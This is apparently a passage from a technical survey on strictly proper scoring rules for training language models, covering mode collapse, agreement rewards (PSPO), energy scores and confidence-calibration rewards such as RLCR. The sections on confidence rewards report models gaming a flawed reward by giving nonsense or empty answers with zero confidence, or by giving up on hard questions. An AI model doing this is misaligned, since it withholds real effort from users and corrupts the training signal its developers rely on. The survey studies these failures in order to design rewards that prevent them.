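With 0/1 rewards on individual outputs, a small β would be harmless if the model could represent any distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) proves that as β approaches zero, the optimum approaches the filtered model, which is the distribution obtained by sampling from the reference model and discarding every wrong output. The filtered model produces only correct outputs and keeps their relative proportions from the reference model.

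Real models may be unable to represent the filtered model. Always producing one correct text is easy, since the model only has to learn the next token at each step, but reproducing the right proportions over all correct texts may require it to coordinate choices far apart in the text. When β is small, a slight gain in correctness outweighs a large loss of diversity, so the best policy the model can represent may be highly concentrated.

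Dymetman illustrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, which are correct if the first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct. His model generates the last token from the middle one alone, so it can't directly compare the last token with the first. It can still produce a correct sequence by repeating one token. At β = 0.2, the trained model puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it puts 97% on 000 alone. The same model could have come much closer to the filtered distribution, but only by producing more incorrect sequences.

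Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction for language models, not a guarantee. Limited representation isn't the only cause of collapse. When he gave the model access to both earlier tokens, so that it could represent the filtered distribution, training from the reference model at a small β still led to collapse. Starting from a model already trained at a moderate β made the collapse much less severe.

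In Fan's class of problems, the model also can't represent the filtered distribution. Matching that distribution would mean answering A or B correctly on every problem, which requires detecting the subtle condition. The model can't detect it, so its most accurate policy is to answer A every time.

### When the most likely answer is enough

Users often want only the answer most likely to be right. On Fan's class, a user who takes one sample does better with the collapsed model, which is right 70% of the time instead of 58%. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, accept that collapse is generally not a problem on benchmarks that assume one correct answer.

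An honest model can recover most of this accuracy through voting. With 15 samples per problem, the majority answer on Fan's class is right about 68% of the time, but this takes 15 times the compute. Lowering the temperature may give similar accuracy with one sample. Users can therefore get the most likely answer from an honest distribution, but they can't recover B's 30% share from a model that always answers A.

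Korbak and colleagues discuss the same objection for tasks such as translation and summarisation, where a user may care only about the best output. They reply that a full distribution also shows how uncertain the model is, that the single most likely text is often poor, and that methods that compare many samples can find a better one.

Less likely answers matter most when the prompt leaves out information that would settle the question. Puri and colleagues give the example of a patient with fever and pain in the lower right abdomen, who may have appendicitis or a kidney stone. A clinician would want to know about both to choose the right tests, even if a model that named only the more likely one would be right more often.

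## Objectives that train the sampling distribution itself

Developers who want a model's samples to follow the right distribution can apply a strictly proper score to the model's sampling distribution. They can use the log loss when they have text for the model to imitate. When they can only check whether a final answer is correct, they have to compute the score from the model's samples.

### Scoring text one token at a time

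The Brier and spherical scores are impractical for whole texts, but developers can apply them to each token and add up the scores. A model that gets every next-token distribution right also gets the distribution of whole texts right. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (Shao, Meng and colleagues, 2024) tested this approach.

They first trained translation and summarisation models from scratch. On all three datasets, models trained with the log score learned fastest and gave the best results, while those trained with the Brier score were slowest and worst. They suggest that the log score benefits from larger gradients early in training and from settings that earlier researchers had tuned for it.

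The result reversed in fine-tuning, when models partly trained with the log score were switched to another score for the remaining steps. On English-to-German translation, this raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, from 27.6 to 28.0 with the Brier score and 28.1 with the spherical score. In training LLaMA-7B to follow instructions, replacing the log score with the Brier score raised average BLEU over four translation tasks from 17.6 to 20.9.

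BLEU graded only one high-probability translation of each sentence, so better translations don't show that the models' distributions became more honest. Fine-tuning with the Brier or spherical score improved both of those scores on test data but made the log score much worse. All three scores have the same optimum, so at least some of these models were still far from it.

The Brier and spherical scores also give little incentive to get many small probabilities right. In one of Shao and colleagues' examples, the target gives one token a probability of 0.901 and 99 others a probability of 0.001 each. A model that gives the first token a probability of 1 falls only 0.01 short of the best expected Brier score and 0.0001 short of the best expected spherical score, but its expected log loss is infinite.

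Later researchers have adapted token-level scores to other kinds of training. *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (2026) trains models on altered versions of the preceding text and gives a Brier version of its objective. *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision* (2026) applies a squared score to models that generate text through continuous vectors.

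### A reward based on agreement between samples

Token-level scores need a reference text, but a developer training a model to reason may have only the correct final answer. Many different texts can lead to the same answer, so the model's probability of giving answer a is a sum over all of them:

q(a) = Σ π(y), over every text y that ends in answer a.

Nobody can compute this sum, but it is easy to sample from the model. The gradient of π(y) is π(y)∇log π(y), so the gradient of q(a) is an average over samples:

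∇q(a) = E[1{a(y) = a} ∇log π(y)],

where a(y) is the final answer in text y. As the split of single-sample accuracy showed, half the Brier score is q(a\*) − ½ Σ q(a)², where a\* is the correct answer. Its gradient is

∇q(a\*) − Σ_a q(a)∇q(a) = E[(r(y) − q(a(y))) ∇log π(y)],

where r(y) is the usual 0/1 reward. The trainer can therefore follow the gradient of half the Brier score by rewarding each sample with r − q(a), treating q(a) as a fixed number in each update.

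To estimate q(a) for a sample with answer a, we can use the share of the other G − 1 samples in its group of G that give the same answer. Each of these samples matches with probability q(a), so this leave-one-out share is correct on average. Counting the sample itself would make the estimate too high.

A sample's reward is thus 1 if it is correct or 0 if it is not, minus the share of other samples that agree with it. In Fan's class of problems from the previous section, A is correct on 70% and B on 30%. If the model answers A 90% of the time, A's average reward is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and B's is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so training makes B more common. If the model answers A 70% of the time and B 30%, both average rewards are zero, and so is the expected update.

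However, the average reward is a poor measure of progress, and the Brier score is a better one. The average reward is zero for the honest model but 0.02 for a model that answers A 60% of the time. The training update doesn't move the model toward this higher reward because it treats q(a) as fixed.

### One group of eight samples

Suppose a model answers a problem eight times. Two samples give the correct answer, A, five give B and one gives C.

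| Answer | r | Share of the other seven that agree | Reward | Reward minus group mean | Dr. GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (2 samples) | 1 | 1/7 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| B (5 samples) | 0 | 4/7 | −0.57 | −0.43 | −0.25 |
| C (1 sample) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 | −0.25 |

Dr. GRPO penalises a common wrong answer and a rare one equally. With the agreement reward, the common wrong answer gets a much larger penalty, while the rare wrong answer gets a positive advantage. This can help if the model's usual approach has failed and it needs a different one, but the reward doesn't indicate which one.

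Unlike GRPO and Dr. GRPO, the agreement reward also gives a signal when all eight answers are wrong, because it discourages any answer that is more common than the others.

### Proper Scoring Policy Optimization

Fan uses this reward in Proper Scoring Policy Optimization (PSPO). Trainers usually subtract the group's mean reward to make updates less noisy, but here that would bring back some of the sharpening that the reward removes.

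The correctness reward r depends on one sample. That sample contributes 1/G of the group mean, so subtracting the mean shrinks the expected update from r by a factor of (G − 1)/G. The agreement share depends on pairs of samples, and each sample belongs to 2/G of the pairs in a group. Subtracting the mean therefore shrinks that part by a factor of (G − 2)/G, which is too much. The expected update becomes

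(G − 1)/G · ∇[q(a\*) − (G − 2)/(G − 1) · ½ Σ q(a)²].

The fraction inside the brackets should be 1 but is too small by 1/(G − 1), so the objective is half the Brier score plus 1/(G − 1) times the agreement term, ½ Σ q(a)².

With eight samples, this extra weight is 1/7, which moves the optimal share of A for the 70/30 class from 70% to 73%. With four samples, the optimal share is 80%. With two, the correction for agreement disappears, and the model should always answer A.

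Fan removes the bias by calculating each sample's baseline from the other samples only. This simplifies to

A_i = G/(G − 1) · (r_i − r̄) − G/(G − 2) · (s_i − s̄),

where s_i is the leave-one-out share for sample i, and r̄ and s̄ are group means. The formula needs at least three samples. In the group of eight, the advantages become 1.19 for A, −0.52 for B and 0.24 for C. PSPO also omits GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, which would make the objective improper again.

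For about the first 80% of training steps, PSPO uses the formula above. It then gradually reduces the weight on the agreement part to zero, so training ends with ordinary accuracy as its objective. This second stage deliberately sharpens the distribution because many users want a single answer. Fan suggests skipping it if users will take a majority vote over many samples.

Song, Kempe and Munos had already proposed a penalty for repeated answers in 2025, whose weight the developer tunes. Fan shows that the objective is strictly proper only if this weight is exactly 1, relative to a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

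### What the PSPO simulations found

All PSPO results come from simulations with small mathematical models. Fan's experiments with trained language models tested GRPO and some other methods, but not PSPO.

In the simulations, every problem had five possible answers and belonged to one of 20 classes. The usual method gave the correct answer for 45% to 85% of the problems, depending on the class. In the setting most favourable to PSPO, each problem also had features that helped identify the exceptions, but the model learned to use them ten times more slowly than it learned a general preference for one answer. The table shows results on new problems in this setting after 2,000 steps, with eight samples per problem.

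| Method | Accuracy of one sample (temperature 0.6) | Accuracy of the most likely answer | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.781 | 0.787 | 0.866 |
| MaxRL | 0.794 | 0.816 | 0.961 |
| Agreement reward minus group mean | 0.787 | 0.819 | 0.971 |
| PSPO, first stage only | 0.779 | 0.821 | 0.978 |
| PSPO, both stages | 0.788 | 0.808 | 0.958 |

PSPO's first stage raised pass@16 to 0.978, compared with 0.866 for GRPO, and the model's most likely answer was also correct more often. GRPO nearly eliminated the correct answer on 21% of the problems where that answer started in the minority, so the model could no longer learn from them. This didn't happen under PSPO's first stage.

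The case for the full two-stage method is weaker. MaxRL, which approximates the log score, did slightly better than two-stage PSPO on all three measures. In the simulation from the previous section, where no features could distinguish the problems, the second stage cut PSPO's pass@16 from 0.903 to 0.708, not far above GRPO's 0.645.

When the model could learn the features as quickly as the general preference, GRPO was slightly more accurate with one sample than two-stage PSPO (0.815 against 0.807), but its pass@16 was lower (0.915 against 0.949). Fan says that only training large models can show which setting they resemble. PSPO also needs a reliable way to tell whether two answers are the same, which is easy for numbers but hard for essays or proofs.

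### The same reward when the probabilities are known

In 2026, several groups developed "decision models", which take a question with a list of options and return a probability for each option without writing any text. The best known is Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe. The company calls its training method reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions (RLCD) but hasn't published the details.

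*Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith et al., 2026) describes an open reimplementation. The model samples an option a and gets a reward of c_a − p_a, where c_a is 1 if the option is correct and 0 otherwise, and p_a is the model's probability for it. This reward replaces the estimated share in the previous one with the exact probability, and its expected gradient is again that of half the Brier score. Because p_a doesn't depend on the other samples, subtracting the group mean shrinks the whole update by the same factor and leaves the optimum unchanged.

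If the correct option is known, though, sampling is unnecessary. Antunes and colleagues then train directly with proper scores, which have the same optimum as the reward but no sampling noise. They recommend the reward for cases where the developer sees only the result of the option the model chose. For example, an office that sends a letter to the wrong department may learn that the choice was wrong without learning which department was right.

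Experiments with trained language models suggest that this kind of reward can work about as well as supervised training. *SanSi* replaced supervised training with the reward after 200 warm-up steps and reached 71.7% accuracy on 10,027 test questions, compared with 72.0% for supervised training, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

*LightDecision-1* (2026) trains models with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters on a mixture of the Brier and log losses. It calculates the Brier loss's ½ Σ p² term exactly and uses sampling only for the part that depends on the outcome. The log loss is also practical because the trainer knows the exact probability of sampling each option and can divide by it. A small penalty for diverging from an earlier version of the model moves the optimum slightly away from the true distribution.

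Two other projects use the name RLCD for a different method. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) and *Chinese Decision* (2026) describe adding random noise to the model's logits, scoring each resulting distribution with a mixture of rules such as the log and spherical scores, and training the model towards the distributions that scored well. *Chinese Decision* limits how low the log score can go, so it doesn't claim that its reward is strictly proper everywhere. It also has no run without RLCD at its larger model sizes, so its results don't show whether the method helped.

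### The energy score

The agreement reward treats answers as either the same or different, which is too crude for quantities such as temperature. The energy score replaces agreement with distance. It extends the continuous ranked probability score to other measures of distance, d:

E[d(X, y)] − ½ E[d(X, X′)],

where X and X′ are again independent samples from the model and y is the true outcome.

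The Brier loss has the same form. If d is 0 for identical answers and 1 for different ones, the energy loss is

1 − q(y) − ½(1 − Σ q(a)²),

which is exactly half the Brier loss.

Two samples are enough to estimate the energy score without bias:

½ d(x, y) + ½ d(x′, y) − ½ d(x, x′).

Suppose the true temperature is 20 degrees. Samples of 18 and 23 have a loss of 1 + 1.5 − 2.5 = 0, while samples of 18 and 19 have a loss of 1 + 0.5 − 0.5 = 1. For single numbers, the loss is zero if the samples fall on opposite sides of the truth, and otherwise equals the distance from the truth to the nearer sample. A model that is too narrow often puts both samples on the same side, while a model that is too wide does so less often if it is centred on the truth, but when it does, even the nearer sample tends to be far away.

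With more samples, the trainer should average the distances over pairs of different samples. Including each sample's zero distance from itself rewards spread too little, which makes forecasts too narrow. Subtracting the group mean in PSPO causes a similar bias. *Decision-Aware Training for Sample-Based Generative Models* (Raeth and Ludwig, 2026) uses the unbiased average.

With squared distance, the two spread terms cancel and leave only the squared error of the model's mean, so the loss elicits the mean but not the rest of the distribution.

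The energy score is especially useful for models that turn random noise into continuous outputs, because the trainer can calculate how changing the model would move each sample. Many machine-learning weather models use it or its one-dimensional version, the continuous ranked probability score. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) applies strictly proper scoring to language models that generate continuous vectors and whose log loss can't be calculated.

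A strictly proper score doesn't guarantee a good result after limited training. Raeth and Ludwig tested a small network on simulated data with two clusters of outcomes, one of which should have contained 40% of the probability. Training with the energy score alone gave that cluster too little probability. They got closer to 40% by adding a loss that penalizes bad decisions based on the forecast. The added loss is proper, so the combination is still strictly proper.

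### Matching a distribution based on reward

Another way to keep a model's samples varied is to choose a target distribution based on the rewards and train the model to match it. The usual target is the optimum of the penalised objective in the previous section, but without the reference model:

p\*(y) = exp(r(y)/α) / Z,

where Z is the normalising constant, as before, and a smaller α favours high rewards more strongly.

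A model that matches this target doesn't necessarily report how often each answer is correct. In the 70/30 class, with A and B as the only possible outputs, the target for each problem favours the correct answer, but the model can't tell the problems apart and must use one distribution for all of them. Minimising the average reverse KL divergence makes the probability of answer a proportional to exp(b(a)/α), where b(a) is the share of problems on which a is correct. Minimising the average forward KL divergence gives the average of the targets.

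| α | Optimal share of A, reverse KL | Optimal share of A, forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 59% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 70% |

Reverse KL gives the honest share of 70% only when α is about 0.47, and a class with different shares would need a different α, so reverse KL is not proper with respect to outcomes. Forward KL becomes proper as α approaches zero, because the target for each problem then puts all its probability on the correct answer and the divergence becomes the log loss. But minimising forward KL requires samples from the target, and in this limit those samples are the correct answers themselves, which must already be available for training.

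*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DMPO, a method designed to approximate forward KL using only the model's own samples. The paper notes that an earlier method, FlowRL, learns Z but still minimises reverse KL. DMPO gives each sample in a group a target share proportional to exp(r/α). It calculates the model's shares from each sample's average log probability per token, then adds the squared difference between the two sets of shares to the GRPO loss.

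The DMPO paper argues that a model that matches these shares perfectly will sample outputs in proportion to exp(r/α). This doesn't follow from its loss, because averaging over tokens changes the target. For two outputs of 500 tokens each, matching the shares makes the ratio of their actual probabilities exp(500(r₁ − r₂)/α) instead of exp((r₁ − r₂)/α). DMPO is therefore not proper with respect to outcomes, and it doesn't exactly match its stated target.

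It still improved trained language models on problems such as finding short routes, where many solutions are valid but some are much better than others. Its solutions scored 43.9% on a quality measure on a text benchmark, compared with 40.1% for GRPO, and 43.1% compared with 38.4% on a version with images. For route-finding, the reward measures how good a solution is, and there are no outcome frequencies for the model to report. A developer may reasonably choose a target that favours good solutions while keeping some variety, but the resulting probabilities reflect that choice and do not measure how likely each solution is to be correct.

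## Rewards for stating an answer together with a confidence

A developer can train a model to state how sure it is, instead of training its sampling distribution. The model gives one answer and a confidence q, its stated probability that the answer is correct, so users don't need to sample it many times to learn how uncertain it is. But because the model chooses the answer, it also chooses the event that q is about. This creates a problem that weather forecasters don't have, since they don't choose which event to forecast.

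### Why a score on confidence alone fails

Suppose an answer is correct with probability p. The expected Brier loss for stating q is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

For any given answer, the best confidence is q = p, which leaves an expected loss of p(1 − p). The forecaster in the rain example couldn't change this remainder, but a language model can change it by writing a different answer. An answer with a 70% chance of being correct has an expected loss of 0.21, while nonsense stated with zero confidence has a loss of 0. The confidence is honest in both cases, so the loss is still proper, but a model can minimize it by deliberately answering every question wrongly with zero confidence.

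Models do learn this policy, as Tan, Lin and colleagues found in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on two sets of mathematics problems and two versions of HotpotQA, a set of questions about supplied paragraphs. With an ordinary correctness reward, accuracy ranged from 21% on the hardest HotpotQA questions to 95% on the easiest mathematics problems. With the Brier loss or the log loss alone, accuracy was at most 0.03% at every level of difficulty.

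A model that already answers well can collapse too. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, started with a model that was right on 63% of HotpotQA questions and trained it further with the Brier loss alone. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy and calibration error both fell to zero. They prevented the collapse by training only the part of the output after the answer, where the model assesses its uncertainty and states a confidence, and accuracy stayed at 62.0%.

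### Correctness minus the Brier loss

Damani and colleagues' main method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), trains the answer and the confidence together. Let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

R = c − (q − c)².

A correct answer gets 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one gets −q². The expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (q − p)² = p² − (q − p)².

For any answer, the best confidence is again p. Stating that confidence gives an expected reward of p², which increases with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

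In Fan's class of problems, where A is correct on 70% and B on 30%, answering A with a confidence of 0.7 gets an average reward of 0.49. Answering A with a confidence of 1 averages 0.40, answering B with an honest confidence of 0.3 averages 0.09, and answering nonsense with a confidence of 0 averages 0.

The reward therefore elicits the mode and its probability. Frongillo and Kash's joint loss for a Bayes risk gives the same reward, up to sign and a constant, when L is the 0/1 loss and the forecast of that loss is 1 − q. The optimal model still answers A every time, so its samples are as concentrated as under ordinary reward maximisation. A user can infer from the stated 0.7 that A is wrong on 30% of such problems, but not that the correct answer is then always B.

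### When a proper score outweighs correctness

The log loss doesn't work the same way. If we subtract it from the correctness reward, an honest model expects p − H(p), where

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

is the entropy of a yes/no event with probability p. The table gives the expected reward for an honest confidence under four rewards.

| Chance the answer is correct | Minus Brier loss only | Correctness minus Brier | Correctness minus twice Brier | Correctness minus log loss |
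|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.23 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the last column, a hopeless answer with a confidence of 0 beats, on average, any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being correct. An answer with an even chance, for example, averages about −0.19. If the Brier loss is doubled, the hopeless answer beats any answer with less than a 50% chance.

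Damani and colleagues derive a general condition. Let S(q, c) be a proper loss and let λ be the reward for a correct answer. An honest model expects

λp − pS(p, 1) − (1 − p)S(p, 0).

As p rises, this changes at the rate λ − (S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)). The small change in the stated confidence has no effect on the slope, because an honest confidence already minimises the expected loss. A better answer therefore never lowers the expected reward if

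S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p.

For the Brier loss, the left side is 1 − 2p, which is at most 1, so λ = 1 is just enough. For the log loss, the left side is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite λ is enough.

Tan and colleagues reduce the condition to a check at one end of the confidence scale. Under any proper rule, the reward for a correct answer never falls as the stated confidence rises, and the reward for a wrong answer never rises, so the gap between them is smallest at a confidence of zero. A developer therefore only has to check that a correct answer stated with almost no confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one stated with the same confidence. In the tangent-line construction, this gap is the slope of the convex function G, so G has to be non-decreasing as well as convex. For RLCR, G(p) = p², which meets the condition. For the Brier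 loss alone, G(p) = −p(1 − p), which fails it because G falls until p reaches ½.

A reward can penalise confident mistakes without limit and still never favour a worse answer. One that Tan and colleagues tested gives q, the stated confidence, for a correct answer and q + log(1 − q) for a wrong one. The reward for a wrong answer falls towards minus infinity as q approaches 1. The log loss can favour a worse answer because of its penalty for correct answers stated with very low confidence.

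Another way to build a reward that satisfies the condition is to average exam scores. Suppose an exam gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a blank and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. A student should answer if her chance of being correct is above t. Now suppose she states a confidence and answers only the exams whose t is below it. Her average score over exams with different values of t is a reward that satisfies the condition. RLCR's reward gives threshold t a weight of 2(1 − t). Tan and colleagues prove that every smooth reward satisfying the condition is a mixture of these exam scores, apart from fixed amounts added for correct and wrong answers.

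Damani and colleagues also trained a model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for declining to answer. This reward taught the model only whether its chance of being correct was above ½, so the confidences it later gave when asked were much less accurate than RLCR's.

### Giving up on the hard questions

A flawed reward can make a model give up on only some questions, which is harder to notice than giving up on all of them. The table shows Tan and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on a version of HotpotQA with two paragraphs removed from each question. Some of the removed paragraphs were needed for the answer.

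| Reward | Easy (% correct) | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7 | 42.5 | 21.0 |
| Correctness minus Brier | 63.2 | 41.8 | 20.3 |
| Correctness minus twice Brier | 53.0 | 23.2 | 9.6 |
| Correctness minus log loss | 20.2 | 6.2 | 2.0 |
| Correctness minus 0.19 × log loss | 62.7 | 42.0 | 20.9 |

Doubling the Brier loss cut accuracy by about a sixth on the easy questions but by more than half on the hard ones, where an honest attempt is most likely to have a negative expected reward. The log loss did no harm when its weight was about 0.19. At this weight, the reward favours worse answers only at confidences below 1/203, and the lowest confidence the model could state was 1/202.

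The condition shows whether a reward favours bad answers, but not whether a model will learn to give them in training. Doubling the Brier loss lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point on one set of mathematics problems, but drove it to almost zero on the other. Damani and colleagues also got mixed results with the log loss. They gave a model up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and asked it to predict the next draw. It could also answer "−1", which was always wrong. With the log loss, the model learned to answer −1 with a confidence of 0 nearly every time, while with the Brier loss it was right 34.4% of the time. But a model they trained on HotpotQA with the log loss didn't collapse, and reached 59.5% accuracy.

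Training with a reward that satisfies the condition can still produce a worse model. The reward with the unlimited penalty for confident mistakes is maximized when the model gives its best answer every time, but training with it reduced accuracy on the easier DeepMath problems from 53% to 33%. Models trained with different rewards that satisfy the condition also differed in how overconfident they were, and heavier penalties for overconfidence generally led to lower stated confidences.

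### How well RLCR works

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. A third of the questions lacked one of the two relevant paragraphs, and another third lacked both. The model reasoned about the question, answered it, analysed what might be wrong and stated a confidence. They used GRPO without a reference penalty. They also didn't divide by the standard deviation, following earlier work on forecasting real events.

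They tested the model on 1,000 questions with both relevant paragraphs present, and on six other datasets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. To measure calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving larger groups more weight.

| Method | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on other datasets | Calibration error on other datasets |
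|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward plus a separate confidence model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness stated confidences of 0.9 or more almost every time. Its calibration error of 0.37 equaled its error rate, as it would for a model that always stated a confidence of 1. RLCR cut the calibration error to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

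RLCR was less good at telling its correct answers from its wrong ones. A model that is right 62.1% of the time would have a Brier loss of 0.235 if it stated a confidence of 0.621 for every answer. RLCR's Brier loss was 0.21, compared with 0.37 for the correctness reward, so lowering every confidence to the average accuracy would have achieved most of the improvement. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It was 0.69 for RLCR, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

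On the other datasets, RLCR's calibration error averaged 0.21, which was less than half that of the correctness reward but seven times its own error on HotpotQA. The averages include a set of common-sense questions on which the overconfident model looked well calibrated only because every method was right about 90% of the time.

The results on mathematics were weaker. After training on 15,000 problems, RLCR had an accuracy of 72.7% and a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 for the correctness reward. A separate confidence model had the same calibration error and was better at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones (0.78 against 0.67), but it takes more compute because it has to be trained and run alongside the first model. The benefit of RLCR also varied with the base model. With OLMo-2-7B, its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.09 instead of 0.38, but with Qwen3-8B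 it was 0.23 instead of 0.36.

Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than the written analysis of uncertainty. Prompting the correctness-trained model to write the same analysis only reduced its calibration error from 0.37 to 0.34, while the RLCR model still had an error of 0.09 when Damani and colleagues told it to skip the analysis. Weighting the votes of the RLCR model's sampled answers by their stated confidence also gave higher accuracy than an ordinary majority vote.

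Later work found that this kind of training can improve calibration while making the ranking of answers worse. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that RLCR and two related methods reduced the Brier loss and calibration error but also the AUROC. The models tried few different confidences for each question. If every sample in a group states 0.9, the model can't learn from the rewards whether 0.6 would have been better. Supervised training beforehand doubled the number of confidences the models tried and improved all three measures. *RL-ARC* (2026) instead has the model state confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

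### Training only the confidence

A developer who is satisfied with a model's answers can train its confidence alone. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, had models answer questions and then state a confidence from 0 to 100. At the position of that number, the model has a probability u_i for each possible confidence i. Their loss is

Σ u_i (c − i/100)².

This is the Brier loss averaged over every confidence the model might state. RLCR estimates that average by sampling, but here the trainer computes it exactly. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected loss is

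p(1 − p) + Σ u_i (p − i/100)².

The first term is fixed because the answer is already written, so giving a worse answer does not increase the reward. The second is linear in the probabilities u_i, so the best model puts all its probability on the number closest to p. For p = 0.667, it always outputs 67. Ordinary reward maximisation causes the same concentration on one output, but here it does no harm because the number itself expresses the uncertainty.

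Averaging the confidences before squaring the error would not work, because a model could get the average right without ever giving a user an honest number. For example, it could output 100 two-thirds of the time and 0 the rest of the time.

Because the loss is proper, training needs only one answer per question, marked correct or wrong, with no prior estimate of p. Li and colleagues used 2,000 answers and trained for four minutes on four graphics processors. An earlier method, SaySelf, sampled 100 responses to each of 90,000 questions to estimate the confidences used as training targets.

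| Model | HotpotQA calibration error, before | After | Average over five datasets, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

All three models were trained with the same loss on the same kind of questions, but Qwen2.5-7B remained badly calibrated even on HotpotQA. Li and colleagues acknowledge that calibration in practice also depends on the data, the model's architecture and how training proceeds.

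One model can state the confidence for another model's answers. They also trained Llama-3.1-8B to judge answers from GPT-4o, whose parameters they couldn't change. Llama's average calibration error was 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own stated confidences.

### Several answers with a confidence each

A single answer and confidence can't tell a doctor which other illnesses to test for. Puri and colleagues therefore extended RLCR to a list of K different answers, each with its own confidence. If c_i is 1 when answer i is correct and 0 otherwise, the reward is

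Σ c_i − (1/K) Σ (q_i − c_i)².

The reward is zero if the model lists the same answer twice. For questions with only one correct answer, the model also loses a bonus for correct formatting if its confidences add up to more than 1.

If answer i is correct with probability p_i, stating confidence p_i maximizes its expected contribution to the reward, which is then p_i − p_i(1 − p_i)/K. This increases with p_i, so the optimal model lists the K answers most likely to be correct and gives the probability of each. In Fan's class of problems, with K = 2, it would list A at 0.7 and B at 0.3, which is the whole distribution. With more possible answers, the list shows the total probability of the unlisted answers but not how it is divided among them.

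When several answers can be correct at once, the reward also doesn't depend on which answers tend to be correct together. Suppose illnesses A and B are both on the correct list for 60% of similar patients, and C is the only correct answer for the other 40%. With K = 2, the optimal model lists A and B, each with a confidence of 0.6. This gives the most correct answers on average, 1.2 per patient, but no correct answer for 40% of patients. Listing A and C would give only 1.0 on average but would always include a correct diagnosis. A reader can't tell from the confidences that A and B are correct for the same patients. To estimate the chance that at least one answer is correct, Puri and colleagues combine the confidences as if the answers were independent. For A and B that gives 0.84, although the true chance is 0.6.

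They trained Qwen3-8B to give three answers and compared these with three samples from a model trained with ordinary RLCR. The tests covered medical diagnosis (DDXPlus), HotpotQA with one or both relevant paragraphs removed, and short programming tasks (MBPP).

| Dataset | Training | Correct answers per set of three | Accuracy of one answer | Tokens per set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus | single answer | 0.65 | 55% | 1,378 |
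| DDXPlus | three answers | 0.77 | 43% | 510 |
| HotpotQA | single answer | 0.22 | 17% | 1,782 |
| HotpotQA | three answers | 0.27 | 19% | 622 |
| MBPP | single answer | 0.89 | 27% | 518 |
| MBPP | three answers | 1.38 | 48% | 251 |

For the three-answer models, single-answer accuracy means the accuracy of the first answer on the list. These models found more correct answers on all three datasets and used less than half as many tokens. But on DDXPlus the first answer was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the model trained to give one answer. The reward doesn't require this drop in accuracy, since the optimal list always includes the most likely answer. But it gives the same credit wherever that answer appears on the list, so the model gets no extra reward for getting the first one right. The three-answer model's confidence in its first answer was still accurate, with a calibration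 error of 0.01.

On HotpotQA, the calibration error for the first answer was 0.31, much worse than the single-answer model's 0.13. The model tended to make its three confidences add up to 1, even though the correct answer was on the list less than 30% of the time. A well-calibrated model would usually have left most of the probability unassigned. The reward penalises the inflated confidences, but Puri and colleagues found that the model didn't explore enough during training to stop producing them.

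*Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) also combines RLCR with a written probability distribution over possible answers. With Llama-3.2-3B, the combination reduced calibration error from 0.29 to 0.25 on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions, and from 0.54 to 0.49 on a difficult set of medical questions. On an easier medical set, it raised the error from 0.10 to 0.13.

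## Why objectives with the same optimum train different models

Every strictly proper score has its optimum at the true distribution, but a trained model rarely reaches it. The size and direction of its remaining errors depend on the data, the model, the shape of the score and the training algorithm.

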